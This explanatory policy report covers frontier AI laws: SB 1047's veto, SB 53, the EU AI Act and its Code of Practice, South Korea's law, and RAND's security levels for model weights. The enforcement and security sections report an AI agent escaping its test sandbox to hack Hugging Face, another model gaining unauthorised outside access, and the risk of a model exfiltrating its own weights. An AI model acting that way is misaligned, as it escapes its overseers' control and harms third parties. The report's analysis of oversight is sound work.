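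In opposing an earlier draft, the California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, argued that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm. That works badly for catastrophes, since the culprit may be dead, abroad or unable to pay for even a fraction of the damage. Bengio replied that open release risks harm that nobody can reverse. Neither side could show how likely such harm was. The ban would have changed little for models far from being able to cause critical harm, but it might have ended open release for models close to that point.

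### Would such duties entrench the large firms?

Regulation meant to restrain the leading firms can end up protecting them from competitors. Compliance has fixed costs, which are a bigger burden for a small company than for a large one. Andreessen Horowitz contrasted big companies' "armies of lawyers" with start-ups that must pay outside counsel. Lofgren and Eshoo worried instead that if only a few major firms had to comply, those firms would have every reason to shape the rules in their own favour.

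The fixed-cost argument is much weaker against SB 1047 than against a licence, because the bill exempted developers below its $100 million threshold and did not make anyone wait for approval. A challenger below the threshold would have had lower compliance costs than the leaders. A company making its first $110 million training run would have taken on every duty at once, but compliance would have to cost $11 million a year to equal even a tenth of the cost of that run, and Andreessen Horowitz gave no estimate.

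Legislators took some precautions against regulatory capture. A nine-member board would have had to approve the state's rules and guidance, with only one seat reserved for the AI industry and no member allowed a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The leading firms would still have had indirect influence through the definition of reasonable care, which compared each developer's protocol with those of its peers. A newcomer with a less extensive protocol would have looked careless if the leaders adopted expensive practices, and the legal standard might have weakened if the leaders all relaxed theirs.

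Google, Meta and OpenAI fought the bill, which is decent evidence that they did not expect to profit from it. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a company can oppose a rule that would hurt its rivals more. The bill could most plausibly have entrenched large developers by restricting the release of open-weight models. Start-ups that can't afford to train a frontier model can build on one that somebody else publishes. If the ban had stopped such releases, they would have had to buy access from a handful of large developers.

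### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and might have to act alone. But he objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so.

Governor Newsom was right that a model's size is a poor proxy for its risk. SB 1047 left out the lower threshold that Biden's executive order had set for biological models. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the threshold for training operations every year, but it could not have changed the $100 million minimum training cost, so a dangerous model that cost less to train would have stayed outside the law. Legislators had made this problem worse by adding the cost minimum to protect small firms.

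If a law misses some dangerous models, that is a reason to widen it, not to exempt the large ones. The veto left models of every size without these duties.

Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, whether or not the setting was risky or the data sensitive. This objection makes more sense for AI used in a hospital or a bank than for the harms the bill covered. Somebody planning a cyberattack would probably use the same general-purpose assistant that others use to summarise their email, and no product label would mark that use as high-risk. The bill also placed its duties on the model's developer, not on a business that built an email tool with the model.

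Newsom's remaining complaint was that the bill did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Lofgren and Eshoo had made a similar point about the immature science. He proposed that a group of researchers led by Li, one of the bill's best-known opponents, work out guardrails for a future law. Wiener protested that Newsom had raised none of this while there was still time to amend the bill. In his press statement, published in full in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said the governor thought that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". But the two complaints are compatible, because a threshold based on size can miss a small dangerous model and burden a large harmless one.

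Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to select models. Legislators had by then dropped the shutdown duty, the compulsory audits and the fines tied to compute cost, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts. They had also dropped the ban on release, although New York's legislature had passed a similar one. Newsom evidently accepted size as a way of choosing which companies must publish their safety plans. A crude threshold does less damage when used for this purpose, because a developer caught by mistake has to write some documents but can still release its model.

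## 2024 to 2026: the European Union's two tiers of duty, and South Korea's law

The European Union's compute threshold triggers heavier duties than SB 53's does. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, while California's legislators were still amending SB 1047. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A developer whose model exceeds the European threshold must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. If the developer does too little, the European Commission can require it to take the model off the market.

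EU legislators split the duties into two tiers. Any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must document it and respect copyright, but only developers of models with systemic risk have safety duties as well.

The lower tier starts at a fairly modest size. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. By the formula given earlier, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, so the model falls in the lower tier. It would need about fourteen times as many operations to reach the upper tier.

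The table covers Articles 52 to 55 of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 52* and *Article 53* and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* contain the text of those three articles.

| Subject | Every provider of a general-purpose model | In addition, providers of models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with regulators | Cooperate with the Commission; if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there | Notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criteria, or of learning that the model will |
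| Documentation | Keep records of training, testing and results for regulators; explain the model's abilities and limits to firms that build on it | The same, with no exemption for open-source models |
| Copyright | Adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content | – |
| Testing | – | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave |
| Risk | – | Assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model |
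| Incidents | – | Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay |
| Security | – | Protect the model and the machines that hold it |

The duties in the middle column mostly concern information. For example, a company that builds a medical chatbot on another developer's model needs to know the model's weaknesses, and a novelist may want to know whether a developer trained on her books. None of these duties requires a developer to find out whether its model could help someone attack a power grid.

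### How a model enters the upper tier

A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it can do at least as much as the leading general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

A developer that notifies the Commission may argue at the same time that its model is an exception. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that this argument has to rest on what the model can do. The argument would therefore be strongest for a developer whose model is mediocre despite using a great deal of compute.

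The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, and how many people and businesses use it. Under Article 52, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

Designation partly addresses Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a small model may be as dangerous as a large one. But only general-purpose models can be designated, so a specialised model trained only on DNA would probably not be covered, just as it is not covered in California.

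The threshold may now cover too many models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a July 2025 statement from the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have upper-tier duties, and they warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. The Commission can raise the threshold, but it was still 10^25 in the Act's text as of 27 July 2026. Until the Commission raises it, a developer well behind the leaders whose model exceeds the threshold must either take on the full set of duties or persuade the Commission that the model does not belong in the upper tier.

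### Modified and open-source models

A company that modifies someone else's model often can't tell whether it has used more than a third of the original model's training compute, which would make it a provider, because the original developer keeps that figure secret. In that case, the Commission's guidelines instead use a third of the compute threshold for that type of model, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

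Someone who removes a model's safeguards with a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning stays far below either figure. The original developer therefore remains largely responsible for that risk and has to consider such tampering when deciding how to release the model.

In the lower tier, open-source developers are exempt from writing the technical documentation for regulators and the guidance for firms that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or require large businesses to ask for separate permission. A developer that qualifies still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content.

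The exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk. This limit makes sense for the safety duties, since a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them. It makes less sense for the duty to explain the model to firms that build on it, because those firms can examine an open model more closely than a closed one.

### From four duties to a procedure

Article 55 states the upper tier's duties in four short clauses. It doesn't specify which tests to run, how much risk is too much or what counts as "undue delay". The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies most of this detail. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led its drafting over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

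A signatory first writes a safety framework. Unlike the frameworks promised in Seoul, it must include an estimate, for each risk the company divides into tiers, of when the company will have a model more dangerous than any it has now. The company must review the framework at least every twelve months and record how and why it made each change. It could still weaken the framework, as some Seoul signatories did, but it would have to put its reasons in writing for a regulator that can fine it. The company must send the AI Office the full, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it.

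During development, the company runs quick, often automated tests at points it chose in advance, such as each time training compute rises by a set amount. Before release, it has to carry out a full assessment, which starts with identifying the risks. According to METR, the assessment must cover four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company also has to consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights.

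It then analyses each risk. It collects outside evidence (such as records of past incidents), tests the model, works out how the harm might happen, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. The testers must try at least as hard as a capable attacker would to bring out the model's full abilities, because weaker testing makes a model look safer than it is.

Next the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, using tiers it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be above what the model can do. The company must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests.

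Suppose a developer decides that models reach its third cyber tier when they complete 50% of a series of simulated break-ins without human help. Its new model completes 43%. If the developer has chosen a margin of ten percentage points, it must treat the model as having reached the tier and apply the safeguards it planned for that tier.

This fixes one of the faults that Stelling and colleagues found in the voluntary frameworks, where many thresholds had no measurable condition. The company still picks the threshold and the margin, and the Code sets no figure for tolerable risk, so a lax company could set its tiers too high for its models ever to reach. The main protection is that the AI Office sees the company's reasoning and can conclude that the company has not done enough to reduce risk under Article 55, even if the company's own framework permits that risk.

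### Outside evaluators, the model report and incidents

Signatories also have to let independent evaluators test each new model, and test their most capable models again at least every six months. METR notes that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days before release. Where appropriate, evaluators should also get a version of the model with few safeguards, so that they can measure capabilities the safeguards would hide.

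A company need not bring in outside assessors in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already passed an assessment. The second is when it has searched properly and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The first exception avoids unnecessary work on minor updates, but it also gives the developer a reason to describe a new model as a minor update, and the developer makes that judgement first.

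The company sends its conclusions to the AI Office in a model report before putting the model on the market. In the report, it describes the model, its safeguards and the role of outside evaluators, and explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. If the company has good reason for a delay, it can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

For a model due out on Tuesday 1 September 2026, external testers would need access by 4 August to have their twenty business days for testing. The company would have to confirm its framework by 18 August and submit the report by release day. The schedule is tight if the testers find something serious in their last week. But neither the Act nor the Code requires the company to wait for the AI Office's approval, so unless the Office objects, the company can release the model as soon as it has judged the risks acceptable.

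After release, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be well after the event. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report, including the root cause, is due within 60 days of the resolution. Companies get more time to report a death than a break-in, possibly because a stolen model or a failing power grid can go on doing damage while officials wait, and because it may take longer to establish that a model contributed to a death.

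### When a developer may not release a model

The Code's release restriction resembles the Seoul pledge. A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before continuing. Depending on the danger, it may also have to withhold the model, limit who can use it, or withdraw it.

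Under the Code, a developer still has to meet its own criteria even if a rival has just released an equally dangerous model. It could try to loosen them, as the Seoul text allows, but it would have to justify the new criteria to the AI Office. As with the rest of the Code, any fine would be for breaking the Act itself.

The Commission's own power comes from the European Commission's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", it may ask a provider to do any of three things:

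- comply with the lower tier's duties;
- reduce a risk, if the Commission's evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The article calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Most disputes would probably end there, because a company would usually prefer its own fix to a recall.

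Article 93 requires a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, but sets no separate test for a recall. Read literally, the article would let the Commission order a recall, the harsher measure, on weaker evidence. But EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, so a court would be unlikely to accept a recall if a filter would be enough.

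SB 1047 would have had a court decide which releases were too risky, whereas European officials decide after studying the company's own documents and can test the model themselves. This partly addresses Lofgren and Eshoo's complaint about immature science, since specialists would at least be the first to judge the evidence. It doesn't help much with open weights, because neither the Commission nor a court could recall downloaded copies.

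### Who signed the Code

About two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Google signed the whole Code but warned that departures from existing copyright law, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

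Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act. His second objection had some merit. As CSIS notes, the Act does not mandate third-party evaluation, which the Code requires for many models. The Act doesn't mention forecasts of future risk tiers either. But Article 55 still binds Meta, which was free to propose another way of complying with it.

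The first list of signatories included Mistral but no major Chinese developer. Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul. It could comply with the Code without publishing anything, because a signatory has to publish a summary of its framework only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. European officials can therefore learn much more through the Code than the public can.

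### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Eight days later, a regulation setting out the procedures took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It covers how companies must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission appoints outside experts, among other things.

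The powers arrived after that summer's security incidents, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI hack from a company blog post.

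On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the advice they receive, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

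A company that doesn't answer gets a second request, and then risks a fine for failing to respond. The Commission spoke more sharply in public. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

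OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The same day, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen was urging companies to release their newest models only after successful safety tests. Signatories of the Code had promised to do so a year earlier.

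### Does the law cover a test that goes wrong?

Constantin reports that lawyers doubt whether the Act covers the two incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the lawyers are right and a developer lost control of an unreleased model during a test, the Commission could not act under these rules unless the developer later released the model.

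The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 makes developers assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, and that those words would mean little if the duty began only on release. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from 2024, also says that the exception for purely internal use does not extend to models with systemic risk. But that passage concerns a model that a company has built into a working system, and a model under test may not qualify. The exemption would not help a company whose model was already on sale when the test took place.

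### Staff and amended dates

Enforcement also depends on having enough qualified people. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit, along with faster hiring and much higher pay for technical staff. They cited Britain's AI Security Institute, which had recruited from the leading developers though it had no regulation to enforce. A team of 36 can read model reports and question a few companies closely, but it would struggle to test every new frontier model itself, and hundreds of models above the threshold would overwhelm it.

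Up to early December 2026, the published enforcement steps were requests for information, and no fine or recall had been announced. Four months is little time to judge the law, because European investigations of technology companies often take years. The requests have at least made developers answer questions that they could ignore under a voluntary pledge.

Legislators have amended the Act through a regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 for uses such as sorting job applications, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate. It did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model providers, and the Commission's consolidated text shows no changes to Articles 51 to 53 or 93.

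Developers have longer, until 2 August 2027, to bring a model into compliance if it was on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The Code's drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models with systemic risk. All three came out early enough to qualify for the later deadline, though their developers may well have retired them by 2027.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

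South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's Act, it covers many uses of AI and adds safety duties for the most powerful models. The government set the threshold for those duties at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and added conditions on how advanced the model is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The model in the earlier example, at 9.6 × 10^25 operations, would be subject to all of the EU's upper-tier duties but none of South Korea's added safety duties.

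A developer above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. It must also set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These duties are similar to the core duties in Article 55, but South Korea has nothing as detailed as the European Code to explain them.

The penalties are far smaller. The ministry can order a developer to stop or correct a violation, and a developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the law's first year, which ends in late January 2027. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford to train a frontier model, so the law's force depends on whether the company is willing to defy a ministry in a country where it wants to do business.

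## 2024 to 2026: what developers must do to protect model weights

A safety filter, an account ban or a recall order works only while the developer controls the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on rented chips, where the developer cannot read the questions, block the answers or shut the model down. The stolen model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but the thief can undo this with a little more training.

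A thief also avoids paying for training, which is nearly all of the expense. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1,000 would buy more than 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

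Model weights are easier to protect because they are so large. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in about 11 minutes over a link of 10 gigabits a second. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying would take more than nine days, and someone might notice the theft in that time. Such a limit would not protect the model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize.

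### Who might steal a model, and how

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 in senior posts at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security) and six government specialists in information security. They sorted attackers into five groups by resources, from amateurs to the most capable states, and listed 38 routes to the weights. They included a route if they found that someone had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

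Some of these routes are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The break-in at LastPass, a password manager company, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer, more than two years after a fix was released. Other routes need little or no hacking. An attacker can bribe or blackmail an employee, get its own candidate hired, or find a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. RAND's list ends with armed break-ins and military takeover.

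The experts then scored each route from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each group of attackers, assuming the target was an average technology company with basic security. Eight routes were probably out of reach for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals would remain exposed to all eight. States are also hard to deter by making attacks more expensive, because they collect software flaws that the vendor doesn't know about and can use each one against many targets for little extra money.

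The scores are educated guesses. The experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed much more about states, whose methods are secret. They broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk.

RAND reports that the weights of a leading model had leaked irreversibly at least once, and arguably twice, citing a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Such a short list is weak evidence that weights are safe, because many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public.

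### Five security levels

RAND defined a security level for each group of attackers and gave each level a benchmark that lists the minimum measures a company would need. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, basic staff training |
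| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but resists copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
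| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Confidential computing processes the weights inside a protected part of the chip, where even the machine's administrator should be unable to read them. Many experts considered it the most promising next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

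The number of layers grows quickly because RAND assumes that a state can break many of them. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of beating any one layer. It gets through two layers 9% of the time, four layers 0.8% of the time, and eight layers less than 0.01% of the time. These figures hold only if the layers are independent, and one bribed engineer with the right passwords might get past several at once. Spending on security against one route of attack also doesn't protect the others, so excellent software security won't stop somebody from walking out with a disk.

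RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 at the time, and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. The main difficulty is that customers want to use the model over the internet. A developer can keep spare copies of the weights offline, but the copy that customers use has to be connected to a network. RAND recommended developing special hardware that would hold the weights and allow only narrow kinds of access, and warned that some of the work could take years.

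The experts agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. They argued most about measures that would slow research. Some insisted that a company must limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. They were also split on output limits like the one in the example above, which some thought extremely useful and others thought both ineffective and harmful to ordinary use.

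*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's security levels to the know-how behind the models. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later using an eighth of the operations. Stealing the methods would let a competitor catch up sooner, but it would still need the chips and time to train a model, whereas it could use stolen weights immediately.

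Know-how is also harder to guard, because it can leak through a conversation at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the first two levels disrupt daily work little, and that a company could probably reach SL3 without becoming unrecognisable. The top two levels could mean shielded rooms, government-standard vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Much of the burden would therefore come from slower research and from staff preferring to work elsewhere, which are hard to budget for. The weight-security clauses in the state laws do not mention know-how.

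### How secure the developers are

Developers have said little publicly that would let outsiders place them on RAND's scale. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on parts of SL4. The speaker stressed that no company had stated this publicly. This is one informed person's estimate, and no outside assessor has published a check of it.

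If the estimate is about right, most developers could stop an opportunistic hacker, might stop a determined employee, and could not reliably stop a state. Public documents do little to reduce this uncertainty. Wang and colleagues gave low scores for weight protection, but those scores reflect only what companies had disclosed.

### What each law requires

Legislators have written the duty to protect model weights in two ways. One requires developers to have good security, and the other requires them to describe the security they have and keep to that description.

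| Instrument | Security duty | Who gets the unredacted details |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Have reasonable protections, suited to the model's risks | The attorney general on request, and the auditor |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (2025) | Have adequate protection; signatories set a security goal and take listed measures or equivalents | The AI Office |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Describe practices for securing unreleased weights, and follow them | The developer keeps them for five years |
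| New York, as amended in 2026 | Describe the same practices "in detail", and follow them | The developer keeps them for five years |
| Illinois (2026) | Publish a framework that covers the protection of weights, from 2028 | The independent auditor |

The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) was the most demanding of the American texts. Before training began, a developer would have needed "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" suited to the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats". Security specialists use that term mainly for state hacking groups, and the bill defined it as a skilled, well-resourced adversary that combines methods such as hacking, physical entry and deception. On RAND's scale, such an adversary belongs around SL4 or SL5. But the bill required only reasonable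 protection, and a court could hardly have found a company unreasonable for failing to reach a level that RAND considered impossible.

Europe's AI Act vaguely requires "adequate" cybersecurity, and the European Commission's Code of Practice adds the detail. A signatory must first define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it means to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do.

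The final Code does not require a particular RAND security level. It mentions the RAND study once, as an example of guidance that a company can compare itself with in its model report. But the Code's minimum goal is close to SL3, because it covers criminals and insiders, who are roughly the attackers that SL3 should stop. A company must also plan for attacks by states only if it "expects" them. A developer whose model can break into power grids would struggle to justify to the AI Office an assumption that no foreign government would want the model.

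To meet the goal, signatories take a long list of measures or find others that achieve the same objectives. They must, for example:

- keep a register of every device and place that holds the weights;
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, as appropriate, with 256-bit security or better;
- check at least every six months who and what has access to the weights;
- run background checks on staff who could reach unreleased weights;
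- test their own staff's integrity from time to time.

Most of these measures correspond to RAND's SL2 and SL3. A few, such as confidential computing and integrity tests, come from SL4, though the Code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate". The Code has no equivalent of SL4's isolated storage or four independent layers. A company may phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable.

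Signatories must treat the model as a possible insider that might copy its own weights out or sabotage other work, and must run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. This requirement may have seemed strange in July 2025, but it seemed much less so a year later, after the OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face.

The Code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model. The duty also ends once the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

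*California SB 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. One is the cybersecurity it uses to stop insiders and outsiders from altering or moving "unreleased model weights" without permission, but the law sets no minimum for those practices. The company must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards. If a recognised standard for protecting weights existed, the company would have to address it, but could do so briefly.

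SB 53 does not define "unreleased", which may lead to disputes. The word most naturally covers any weights that the developer has not published, including those of a model that customers use through the developer's servers. A developer could argue that it covers only models that are not yet on sale. That reading would leave out the models that thieves know most about, and a court would probably reject it.

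New York started out closer to SB 1047. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required a safety protocol that included "reasonable" administrative, technical and physical protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced the protocol with a framework whose requirements legislators copied from California, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Lawmakers in both states therefore passed a duty to have reasonable security, but neither duty will take effect.

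The text published by the New York State Senate (2026) still differs from California's law in two ways. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the protection of weights, which makes a vague description harder to defend. New York also chose its Department of Financial Services to write and enforce rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leader in regulating cybersecurity for almost a decade. Its rules could matter more than the statute's wording, depending on how broadly the department interprets its powers.

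Illinois also requires an independent audit. From 1 January 2028, a developer's framework must cover cybersecurity protections for model weights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must give the auditor the unredacted material it reasonably needs, but may impose security conditions. The auditor assesses whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework requirements. An auditor could therefore discover that a developer had skipped security tests it promised, but would not necessarily object that the tests were too easy.

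### Thefts that nobody has to report

SB 1047's 72-hour reporting rule would have covered a theft of weights that raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The original New York bill, as posted on the New York State Senate's website, also counted theft as a safety incident if there was evidence of increased risk.

SB 53 is much narrower. Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that late changes to the bill had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. New York's final text has the same condition. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and secretly used it, neither state would receive a theft report under these clauses until someone was hurt and the developer connected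 the injury with the theft. Signatories of the European Code must report such a breach within five days.

This is a serious gap in laws that otherwise rely on information. Officials who learned of a theft early might alert hospitals and power companies, or look for the culprit. A report made after someone has been injured is mostly useful to investigators.

### A modest plan that the developer keeps

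A hypothetical company has €2 billion in yearly turnover and sells access in Europe and the United States to a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. In its published plan, the company promises to encrypt the weights, keep them on its own servers, require multi-factor login and hire outside testers once a year. According to the plan, these measures should stop opportunistic criminals. The plan includes no specific measures against insiders or states, and 300 employees can copy the weights. The company does everything it promised. In March 2027, an engineer who has quarrelled with his manager copies the weights and sells them abroad.

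In California, the company has probably not broken the law. It described its practices for securing the weights, followed them and did not exaggerate them. It doesn't have to report the theft, because nobody has been injured. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives almost the same result, unless the department has written stricter rules or finds the description not detailed enough. In Illinois, an auditor reviewing the same plan in 2028 would probably find substantial compliance.

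European law treats the company differently. If it signed the Code, it has failed to follow it, because its security goal had to cover insiders, and it neither limited access to the weights nor ran background checks. If it didn't sign, it must show another way that its protection was adequate, which is hard to do after the theft. The Commission could fine it up to 3% of turnover, or €60 million, for breaking the Act.

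SB 1047 would probably have applied to the company too. An attorney general could have argued that letting 300 people copy a dangerous model was unreasonable, especially if competitors allowed only 30. The company would have answered that its precautions were normal in the industry. That defence might have worked if most developers really were between SL2 and SL3.

A more ambitious competitor might promise SL3 measures, including a quarterly test by an elite outside team, and then skip one test. Its weights would still be far safer than the first company's, but it would have violated SB 53 and could owe up to $1 million. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, and a cautious lawyer would advise both companies to do so. Large customers and insurers may push for stronger promises, since they can read the frameworks too.

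### Prescribed standards or flexible ones

A law could require SL3, or SL4 for the most dangerous models. The main reason to consider such a rule, according to RAND, is that general cybersecurity guidance, such as the framework from the US standards agency NIST, increasingly lets each organisation define its own needs. Organisations then reach very different conclusions about what counts as secure. That is tolerable when a company bears its own losses. But when a stolen model is used in an attack, the developer loses its investment and its lead over competitors, while the victims bear the harm from the attack. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security.

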